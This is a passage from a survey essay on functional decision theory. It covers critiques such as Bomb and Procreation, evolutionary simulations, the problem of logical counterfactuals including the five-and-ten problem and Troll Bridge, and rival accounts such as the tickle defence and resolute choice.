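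MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities are the right standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities avocado is the better choice, yet you should obviously take the hummus. Demski answers that these probabilities favour the policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, which means taking the hummus. His answer shows that FDT does not ignore evidence, but it does not help with Bomb, where the policy with the best average outcome differs from the best response to the evidence.

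A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, argues that following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave people worse off. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1. After the toss you can refuse to pay, and the predictor pays you only if it predicts you would have paid had you lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents a bet on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay, so the predictor doesn't pay her and she gains nothing. Critics can reply, as Burgess did about the transparent boxes, that she would have done well to commit before the toss to paying, but has no reason to pay once she has lost.

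Others blame the extreme stakes. One commenter thinks most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although that choice has nothing to do with FDT. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor make more mistakes. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the policy of going left costs $10 on average and the policy of going right costs $99. The choice is no longer horrifying, but following FDT still means knowingly giving up $900 when you see the fine on the left, because going left then costs $1,000 and going right costs $100.

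Both sides can accept every figure in these calculations. They disagree about whether possibilities you have already ruled out should affect what you do now. Critics hold that an act is rational only if it is best given everything you know when you act, while FDT's defenders hold that an act is rational if it belongs to the policy that was best before you made the observation. The rarity of the situation does not count against the critics, because they are asking what you should do once you are in it. The horrible death does not refute the defenders either, because they have already included it in their calculation at its original probability.

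### Good dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Such blackmailers are extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never face another. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that he cannot prove this from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

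He thinks they have treated two tasks as one. An engineer who wants to build a successful agent may have good reason to make it the kind that refuses blackmail, but it does not follow that refusing is rational for an agent who has already received the demand. MacAskill draws a similar distinction using chess. A player wins by checkmating the king, but will win more often by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act, even though a cooperative disposition is the right one to have if other people can tell what you are like.

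Demski replies that separating the levels makes the conflict clearer without removing it. As Yudkowsky had argued for TDT, CDT agents would often choose to replace their own procedure, whereas FDT recommends its own use. This counts against CDT only if the best procedure must always produce rational acts, and MacAskill denies that it must. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because no human brain could carry out its calculations at every moment, and because anyone would do better with another theory in a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake.

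In Procreation, another of Schwarz's cases, FDT recommends a choice that a sensible engineer would not build an agent to make. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man might well never have been born, so FDT recommends having children.

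Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to the man, a life with children 40, and never existing 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended staying childless, there would be only a 10% chance that his father had him anyway. FDT then values staying childless at 10 and having children at 40. But he already exists, so by staying childless he can have the life worth 100.

Bomb hardly ever harms people who follow FDT, but in Procreation everyone who faces the choice and follows FDT ends up miserable. Nobody has predicted the son's choice, and an engineer designing only the son could make him prefer a childless life without affecting the father. FDT takes the father's choice into account because he used the same decision function, and FDT evaluates what would happen if that function had a different output everywhere it is used.

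A commenter on Schwarz's blog argues that the case is incoherent. If the father had children for the same reason as the son, then so did the grandfather, and the explanation goes back forever without reaching an ancestor who had some other reason. Schwarz answers that none of his cases was meant to be deterministic in the commenter's sense, so nothing in them is impossible. FDT's followers do better here in one statistical sense, since their policy makes them more likely to be born, although Schwarz says he cannot see any such sense. But the son can count this as a reason to have children only if he gives weight to the possibility that he was never born, which he knows to be false.

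### The 2026 exchange

Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in a June 2026 post. Its main complaint, which MacAskill had also made, is that FDT gives no definite advice until someone can say when two processes run the same algorithm. The post also includes a new case against FDT's verdicts, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years later. You wake up, and when the thirty years have passed, FDT recommends cutting off the leg.

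This case is harder for FDT than Bomb in one respect, because FDT's followers cannot say that they will almost never face the choice. Nearly all of them wake up, and nearly all of those who do lose a leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of the rescue and the leg in place of the $1,000. But here you have made no promise and owe nobody thanks, so you lack the ordinary moral reasons that make paying the driver seem right.

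*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), one of the replies that followed in July, compares Bomb with a ransomware attack in which a criminal encrypts a company's files and demands $100 to restore them. The attack costs the criminal money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company whose policy is to refuse will almost never be attacked, but it loses its files if the criminal wrongly expects it to pay. The post treats this as an old problem in game theory, whether to keep a commitment that is no longer beneficial. It sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy" and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle who is right.

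The comparison makes going left look like ordinary firmness. But it appeals partly because real companies have reputations and expect further attacks, so refusing once may protect them later. MacAskill's case rules out such benefits by making you the last person in the universe.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) discusses the claim that FDT brings its followers more utility, which is related to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Bentham's Bulldog had described a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The paper pairs this predictor with one who does the opposite and gives the two equal weight, so that they cancel out. It does the same with predictors who reward people for holding a particular theory. This leaves roughly the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares call fair, on which FDT does at least as well as CDT.

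The equal weights are an assumption, and a total over many problems is still a score for a policy. The reply also assumes that predictors simulate people perfectly. If they do, nobody who would go left ever sees a bomb, so the argument doesn't cover the Bomb problem. One commenter concludes that CDT is about the most rational act in a given situation, while FDT is about the most rational algorithm across all situations. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) similarly proposes treating FDT's odd verdicts as cooperation with your past self.

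### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had FDT agents compete with others in a computer simulation, hoping to get past the philosophical dispute. In each generation, the agents played a game many times. The program then copied 1% of them, favouring high scorers, and removed 1%, favouring low scorers. It also changed 0.1% to a randomly chosen type.

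The first game was a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player got 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, he got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of agents who always cooperated, agents who always defected (as CDT recommends), and FDT agents. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. Their average expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they went on to dominate the population.

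The FDT agents' success depended on how well they could recognise each other. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they began to take over. They also took over when about 90% of the starting population were CDT agents, but only with random mutation. Without it, the proportions stayed roughly the same.

In the second game, 3,000 agents faced transparent boxes offering 1,000 and possibly a further 10,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. With those figures, an FDT agent averages 9,910 a round and a CDT agent averages 1,100. FDT took over within 100 generations, or within 200 when the population started out entirely CDT. When the rewards were random and the predictor's accuracy was set randomly above 50%, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

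In the third game, everyone tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents would guess as they did, while CDT agents left other CDT agents out of their estimate. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper concedes that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow. A CDT agent can estimate what others like her will guess, so the result is weak evidence against CDT.

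The transparent-box game bears most directly on the dispute, and critics already accept its result. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but admits he cannot prove that this test is better. In Topper's game, every FDT agent who sees two full boxes scores 1,000 less in that round than if she had taken both. FDT agents still spread because the predictor fills their boxes so often. The simulation therefore measures the value of a policy rather than the value of the individual act, which is what the critics are asking about.

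A simulation of Bomb would almost certainly never include an agent choosing to go left after learning that a live bomb is there. In a billion rounds, the chance that any agent who goes left would meet a live bomb is about one in a million billion. Agents who go left would save $100 a round and take over the population.

Selection also acts on behaviour, whatever reasoning produces it. Schwarz notes that a causal agent will refuse blackmail if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, and will cooperate with her twin if she cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as her own. He says he would build a causal agent who cares about other people if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours. Topper's simulation had no such agents, so it cannot show whether FDT would have beaten them.

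## Can we say what would follow from a different output?

FDT recommends going left in Bomb on the grounds that the predictor would almost certainly have planted no bomb if your decision function had answered "left" on seeing one. Every calculation in TDT and FDT relies on a logical counterfactual like this, a statement about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output.

An ordinary counterfactual describes something that could have happened, such as your taking the bus today instead of the train. But if a deterministic decision function returns "two boxes" for a given input, it could not possibly return "one box" for that input. *Functional Decision Theory* compares such a function to the sum 6288 + 1048, which is 7336 as a matter of logic. An agent who compares the two answers must therefore suppose at least one impossibility. Philosophers call a conditional with an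 impossible if-clause a *counterpossible*.

### Why impossible suppositions cause trouble

In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If we suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, while still knowing that it is 7336, subtracting one from the other gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by a million then shows that a box with $1,000,000 in it holds the same amount as an empty one. In the same way, an agent who adds a false claim about her own output to all the mathematics she knows can derive any payoff. She has to set some truths aside while she supposes a different output, and she needs a way to decide which.

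The usual account of counterfactuals considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the if-clause is true, and asks what else is true there. If the if-clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the account counts the counterfactual (called a counterpossible) as true by default. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of whales, which could not have been fish. On the usual account, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also true that if whales were fish they would behave just as they do. Likewise, if your function returns "two boxes", it is true that the opaque box would have been full if the function had returned "one box", and also true that the box would have been empty, so the account doesn't help you choose.

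Some philosophers add impossible worlds and rank these by similarity to ours too. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tries this with Yudkowsky and Soares's sum, 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, the nearest world he can imagine in which the sum has a different answer has no atoms and nothing of value in it. That doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a world just like ours except for the function's answer and whatever depends on that answer.

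They consider getting around the problem by asking what would happen if you decided by a different function. Suppose you actually run a function d, which the predictor has examined, and you compare it with alternatives. If you imagine only yourself switching to another function, her forecast stays the same and the two-boxing functions do better. To avoid this, you have to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the alternative, which is another impossible supposition.

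Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", because people already reason in this way. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works for an agent who has no idea what she will do. But an agent who knows her own program may be able to work out her choice before making it, and if she then supposes that she chooses differently, she is supposing something she can prove false.

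### The five-and-ten problem

A simple puzzle shows how badly this can go. A program has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the game. Write A for the amount it takes and U for the amount it ends up with. The program works like this:

1. Search, for a long but limited time, for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
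2. If the search turns up a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express claims about programs and proofs. The program takes the $5, even though the rule seems to prevent this by requiring a proof that the smaller bill pays better.

The trouble comes from a statement S: "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its if-clause is false. Suppose the search finds a proof of S.

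- Because 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
- It therefore ends up with $5, which makes the first half of S true.
- It does not take the $10, so the second half of S has a false if-clause and is true as well.

So if the program can prove S, then S is true. This argument uses only the program's code, so Peano arithmetic can also prove "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem (1955), any such system that proves this also proves S. If the search runs for long enough, the program will find a proof of S and take the $5.

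Löb's theorem depends on a statement that refers to itself:

1. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable. "L is provable" is provable too, because the system can check the proof of L. Putting these together, S is provable.
3. The argument about the program showed that if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
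4. That conclusion is equivalent to L, so we have now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, S follows from step 3.

(For a search with a time limit, the argument needs a version of the theorem that keeps track of the lengths of proofs.)

The program has not proved anything false. It can also prove, directly from the rules, that if it takes the $10 it will have $10. Given S, taking the $10 would leave it with both $10 and $0, which is impossible, so proving S amounts to proving that the program will not take the $10. The researcher Jessica Taylor discusses such "spurious counterfactuals" in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. An agent becomes certain too early of what it will do. Any disaster then follows trivially from the other act, so the agent does what it was certain it would do.

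One remedy is the "chicken rule". The program first looks for a proof that it will not take a particular bill, and if it finds one, it takes that bill immediately. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot contain such a proof, so it cannot prove S either, and the program takes the $10.

The remedy fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It will then cross only if the chicken rule forces it to, which happens only if the system has proved that it will not cross. If it does cross, the system can also prove that it crosses, so the system is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Hence if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.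 The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore never crosses, even though the bridge is safe.

CDT avoids these traps by overriding the physical act in its model and ignoring the program that produces it. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to show why this works. A delivery robot guarantees the shortest route, launches a pizza on a trajectory that takes an hour, and gets sued. The customer's simulation shows that another launch would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a fully accurate simulation would include its programming, which never chooses that launch. Since nobody can check, it claims that launch would have taken six hours. The judge rightly accepts the customer's simulation, which leaves the robot out and lets the user set the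 launch by hand.

FDT cannot leave the program out, because Newcomb's predictor based her forecast on it. An FDT agent has to change the program's answer in two places, the agent's own act and the predictor's forecast, and keep the rest of the world fixed.

### Where the graph would come from

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would adjust an agent's beliefs to a scenario where a given logical sentence holds. They admit they do not know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a ready-made dependency graph instead. With the right graph, the five-and-ten problem is easy, because setting the output to "$10" makes the payoff $10, whatever the agent can prove about her actual output.

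But the graph contains exactly the information that the operator was meant to supply. Pearl worked out how to recover the graph for ordinary causes from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. The paper calls this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT and leaves open whether Pearl's framework can solve it.

We could try to work out what would follow from a different output by starting from patterns of probability, as with causal diagrams. In Yudkowsky's calculator example, the product screens off one display from the other, which suggests giving the product its own node in the diagram.

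The pattern disappears once you have worked everything out, because every mathematical claim then has probability 0 or 1, and learning one cannot change the probability of another. To recover it, you would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, and different states could give different graphs. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes, passes through a series of such states but has no rule for picking one. You might avoid relying on ignorance by measuring how much an argument for one claim shortens the best argument for another.

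Neither approach is sure to show which way the arrows point. An arrow from your output to the prediction fits the same probabilities as one in the opposite direction, but FDT recommends taking one box on the first graph and both boxes on the second. More facts may settle the direction, though someone still has to choose which facts to include. A full definition must also specify whether setting a node overrides observations downstream of it. That question left TDT's verdict on Parfit's hitchhiker in dispute.

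### Imagining a different program

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT often needs no impossible suppositions. The sentence "if the tallest person in the room were under five feet, the shelf would be out of reach" can mean that a particular person is shorter, or that the room is full of shorter people. Similarly, "if my algorithm returned 'one box'" can mean that the algorithm you actually run returns "one box", which is impossible if it in fact returns something else. It can also mean that you run some algorithm that returns "one box", which is possible.

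Kocurek thinks the second reading suits most people, since they don't know which function describes how they decide. In his view, it is arguably enough to give FDT's usual verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the medical cases. An agent needs the impossible reading only if she is certain that she would be running the same function even if its output were different. Few humans are certain of this, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be, and FDT was designed with such agents in mind.

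The possible reading does not cover everything FDT is supposed to explain. If a predictor examined you, your having a different algorithm would have changed what she found through ordinary causation. But a twin on the far side of the universe might have arrived at your decision function independently. If you had a different function, your twin would still have the old one, so on this reading you would have no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. FDT recommends cooperating based on what would happen if the shared function itself gave a different answer.

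For cases like this, Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, you consider an interpretation in which "+" stands for some other operation. Schwarz worries that supposing both a claim and its negation seems to give each probability 1, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's "not" has changed its meaning under the supposition, while the theorist who adds up the probabilities still uses the ordinary "not".

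Kocurek admits that the method needs a way to choose among many interpretations. The "+" sign might stand for an operation that differs from addition only for this pair of numbers, or for one that adds 1 to every sum. Newcomb's problem raises the same question. One-boxing is the better choice if we reinterpret the name of your decision function wherever it occurs, including in the description of the forecast, but two-boxing is better if we reinterpret it only in the description of your act. Kocurek, himself a causal theorist, says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable.

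Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* takes an approach close to Kocurek's possible reading. A robot reads its source code, "A", takes action X, and later checks that "A" does produce X. It still believes it could have done Y. Taylor suggests that if it had done Y, it would have had different code, say "B", and would have read "B" instead, so we don't need to imagine a contradictory world.

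A commenter objects with a repeated version of five-and-ten. Over many rounds, a robot has learned that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine being a robot whose code goes right despite that history. Such robots may exist mainly in very different worlds, where going right pays $100, and the robot might go right to imitate them. Taylor answers that imagining a perfect optimiser picking the worse path is even stranger. That may be so, but the commenter's concern was that the payoff in a very different world matters little to what the robot should do in this one. Taylor grants that her proposal is not yet a full theory.

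### When do two processes compute the same function?

Even with a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, an FDT agent would have to know which parts of the world compute her decision function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works just like ours, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreign sign means "negative", the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same either way, so what it computes depends on how people read it. MacAskill thinks this is equally true of you and a predictor's simulation of you.

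A defender can answer the calculator example by saying that FDT does not require the two algorithms to be identical. On either reading, the foreign display is the ordinary answer with its sign reversed, so a graph can have an arrow from the sum to both displays and a rule for converting one into the other. The difficulty returns if nothing limits the conversion rules, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation, almost any complicated process counts as running almost any algorithm. In MacAskill's example, if part of the US economy happened to match your decision function in some such way, you would have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice of boxes. FDT therefore needs a principled limit on which matches count.

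In his other example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases her forecast only on which you are. She is not modelling your reasoning, so FDT treats the link between her forecast and your choice as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking two boxes. MacAskill points out that most practical ways of predicting people are more like this than like simulation. Demski suggests that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods.

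There is a continuous range between the two extremes. Someone who starts with your birthplace might add your schooling, then your past choices, then the arguments you find convincing, until her notes amount to a model of how you decide. MacAskill describes a similar series in which a simple physical process that affects both your choice and the money gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change in the process could matter so much.

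A switch in recommendation is not a fault if the two options are worth almost the same on either side of it, as they are when EDT switches at a predictor accuracy of 50.05%. If FDT treats the forecast's dependence on the agent's decision function as all or nothing, however, then at 99% accuracy two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 just before the switch and one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 just after it. The agent could smooth out this jump, as a timeless agent can, by assigning a probability to that dependence. But if MacAskill is right that there is often no fact about which function a process computes, it is unclear what she would be assigning a probability to.

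### Do the counterfactuals exist at all?

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (posted as jessicata, October 2026), Taylor argues that the difficulty is more than technical because the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist. She concludes that FDT is ill-defined and cannot be adequately formalised. She criticises the rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and explicitly leaves TDT and UDT aside. The title alludes to the fable in which the mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but none of them can put it there.

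She states the problem in terms of Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computers, and a base theory such as Peano arithmetic. The theory is consistent, and whenever a machine halts with a certain output, the theory can prove that it does. A *computational logical counterfactual* supposes that a machine behaves differently than it actually does.

If your decision procedure returns "two boxes", the base theory proves it. Adding the supposition that it returns "one box" produces a contradiction, so you must first remove something from the theory. Removing too little leaves the contradiction in place, but removing too much may lose the connection with the predictor. Suppose she used a shortcut, a different program that provably gives the same answers as yours. If the proof that the programs agree relies on principles you have removed, nothing follows about her forecast. A successful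 account would therefore have to specify what to keep, since the true facts about the two programs do not determine it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they never claimed to describe impossible worlds. They compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which help it make a decision. On that view, a graph is good enough if agents who use it choose well, even if it isn't true of anything. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs bring them the most utility in typical situations. This would give FDT some practical content, but it wouldn't answer Taylor, because a graph that has worked in familiar cases might not fit a new one.

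Defenders can also point out that the standard cases stipulate the graph. Newcomb's problem includes a predictor who models you accurately, and Bomb includes a simulation with a known error rate. Nobody arguing about those cases has much doubt about which arrows an FDT agent would draw, so the dispute about whether to go left in Bomb can continue without a general theory of counterpossibles. CDT also starts from a graph that it does not provide.

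This is a fair reply to anyone who says that FDT gives no verdict on its own textbook examples, but FDT is still in a weaker position than CDT. Someone who doubts an arrow in a causal graph can often test it, for instance by turning on the sprinkler and seeing whether the pavement gets wet. No experiment can make a function return something other than what it returns. Outside textbook examples, we are also rarely told where the arrows go. A friend who guesses what you will do may rely partly on your habits and partly on imagining how you will reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, you should cooperate only if the chance that the other player's reasoning mirrors yours is above 75%. FDT, which MacAskill calls "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", has no method for working out that chance.

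## Other theories of when to take one box

An FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed function gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. Several rival theories avoid this because they add no node for a shared computation, and some of them still recommend both taking one box and chewing the gum.

### The tickle defence

Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He holds that a rational agent should care only about what an act is evidence for. EDT needs no information about causes, so he thinks we should prefer it unless CDT gives better advice. CDT does seem to give better advice in the chewing-gum case. Ahmed answers with the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s.

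The defence starts by asking how the gene gets people to chew gum. Most plausibly it gives them an urge, or "tickle", that they can notice before they choose. Suppose that 95% of people with the urge carry the gene, and 5% of people without it. Your risk of dying is then as follows:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| You feel the urge | 85% | 95% |
| You don't feel the urge | 12% | 15% |

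The simple evidential calculation compared the top left figure (85%) with the bottom right (15%), but you know which row you are in before you choose. Feeling the urge is bad news, and giving up gum doesn't change that. Chewing lowers the risk in both rows, so EDT recommends it.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz identifies two assumptions behind this argument. One is that the gene works by causing a desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that instead affects whether people carry out their intentions. Ahmed replies that you would then be choosing only whether to *try*, and since trying is no evidence of the gene, EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this reply.

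He is more worried about the other assumption, that you know your own desires. Decision theory tells you to do what is best given your actual beliefs and desires, which you could do even if you couldn't describe them. Ahmed suggests that you would discover the desire as you deliberated. Schwarz answers that once you are certain what you will do, you have already decided, and until then the prospect of giving in is still bad news.

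He illustrates the problem with smoking, in a world where it is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Carriers want to smoke so badly that they would choose smoking with cancer over a healthy life without cigarettes. You lack the gene and would enjoy smoking only slightly, but you aren't certain of either fact. Every carrier ends up smoking, so abstaining would show that you lack the gene, and EDT therefore tells you to give up a harmless pleasure. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. A desire that strong would also be hard to overlook, and anyone who noticed that she didn't have it could smoke without learning anything new about whether she has the gene.

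A gene that produces no noticeable urge is a more serious difficulty. In Yudkowsky's fuller version of the chewing-gum case, the gene determines which decision procedure a brain runs. Ahmed considers this kind of gene absurd, because a real one would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule would not affect whether they smoked. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it and would like to smoke. Eells objected instead that rational people all use the same rule, so a gene cannot affect which rule they use. But that holds only if none of them ever makes a mistake about decision theory, and Neal takes the long debate over Newcomb's problem as proof that many people do.

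Your choice is the first sign of whether you carry this gene, so EDT recommends not smoking. It also seems to recommend paying a small sum for a genetic test and then smoking regardless of the result, which Neal finds clearly irrational. Ahmed answers a similar case by saying that you face different problems before and after the test, because your choice is evidence about your genes only while you don't know the result. This is consistent, but it will reassure only people who already accept that such evidence should guide a choice.

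### Does the same reasoning lead to two boxes?

Eells thought that an evidential agent should take both boxes, just as she should chew the gum. The prediction and the choice are correlated although neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. That cause can affect a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, she learns nothing more from her choice about the common cause, or about the box. On this view EDT and CDT agree in both cases, and one-boxers can no longer appeal to EDT, the best-known theory thought to support them.

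Ahmed still takes one box, which he can do because the tickle defence depends on what the predictor has detected. If the predictor reads only your first inclination, you can notice that inclination too. When you notice that you lean towards one box, you can be confident that the opaque box is full whatever you then choose, so EDT recommends taking both.

Ahmed thinks this may have happened in an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a very good program had analysed their earlier choices in a series of games and predicted what they would do next. They also said that 92% of those who had taken one box had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. In fact there was no program. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. Ahmed speculates that they believed the program had identified their initial inclinations, in which case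 EDT would have favoured taking both. Neal agrees that this would follow, but sees little reason to think they believed it.

EDT still recommends taking one box when the predictor follows your reasoning to its end. Ahmed makes the point about two prisoners who share a mechanism of deliberation. Neither can work out what the other will do from her own beliefs, desires or passing inclinations, because she would also have to know which option they lead to, and she learns that only by deciding. Likewise, if the predictor has modelled your deliberation, no earlier inclination, or "tickle", reveals its result, so your choice remains evidence about what is in the box.

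EDT can therefore recommend the popular combination of taking one box and chewing gum, but only if the gene works through something you can notice before you choose and the predictor's method does not. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows a common cause to act through deliberation in the prisoners' case but rules it out in the medical one. If a gene can act through deliberation, EDT recommends giving up gum. TDT still recommends chewing, because the output of your reasoning doesn't affect who inherited the gene.

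### Dispositions and plans

Other philosophers base the case for taking one box on what the agent was like, or had resolved to do, before she chose. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for her at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but less than perfectly.

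In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 2, cheating a cooperator 4 and being cheated 1. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a straightforward maximiser meets one of them, she manages to cheat with probability q. The average results are

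- Constrained maximiser: 2 + p/2 − q/2
- Straightforward maximiser: 2 + q

The constrained disposition is better if p is more than three times q. Gauthier's argument depends mostly on a further principle, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to perform the acts it leads to. By this principle you should take one box, because the predictor fills the box for people disposed to take one box. You should also chew the gum, because people's dispositions don't affect whether they have the gene.

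Parfit rejected the principle. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He tells the robber to go ahead and hurt them, and the threats become useless. Taking the drug was rational, but it does not follow that what he does under its influence is rational. Joyce and other two-boxers likewise hold that even if it is rational to acquire a disposition to leave the $1,000 behind, it does not follow that leaving it behind is rational.

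In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier narrowed his principle, arguing that you should carry out a plan only if you can expect to do better by continuing with it than you would have done if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, since he ends up $1,000 poorer but alive. So does a plan to leave the $1,000 beside a full transparent box. A plan to go left in Bomb fails once you see the bomb, because without the plan you would have lost only $100. A plan to pay the mugger also fails once you have lost the coin toss, so you should keep your money. Many people would be happy with all four verdicts. But a mugger who foresaw the refusal would pay you nothing on heads either, so someone who follows the test loses the average gain that UDT and FDT were designed to secure.

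Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends keeping to plans more directly. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts which plans she would later abandon and picks the best of those she would keep. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan overall and keeps to it because she adopted it. A resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay and then pays. But resolute choice requires a plan that the agent actually made. If you first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, you have no plan to keep, and the theory gives you no new reason to leave the $1,000. FDT doesn't require an actual plan, since its agents act as though they had planned for situations they never considered.

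The 2026 proposal to recast FDT as "commitment theory" is meant to fill this gap with a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Its author says this reproduces FDT's recommendations without claiming that going left in Bomb is a rational act. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how to make our future selves act irrationally. This view is close to Parfit's, and a causal theorist could accept nearly all of it.

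But a commitment made today has no effect on a predictor who examined you yesterday. The author answers that hardly anyone has ever predicted people closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of ordinary life, but it does not help someone who faces such a predictor. The author concedes that whether anyone could keep the commitment while looking at a live bomb is an empirical question. The author also treats the dispute between EDT and CDT as a separate matter, so the proposal alone does not settle whether to chew the gum.

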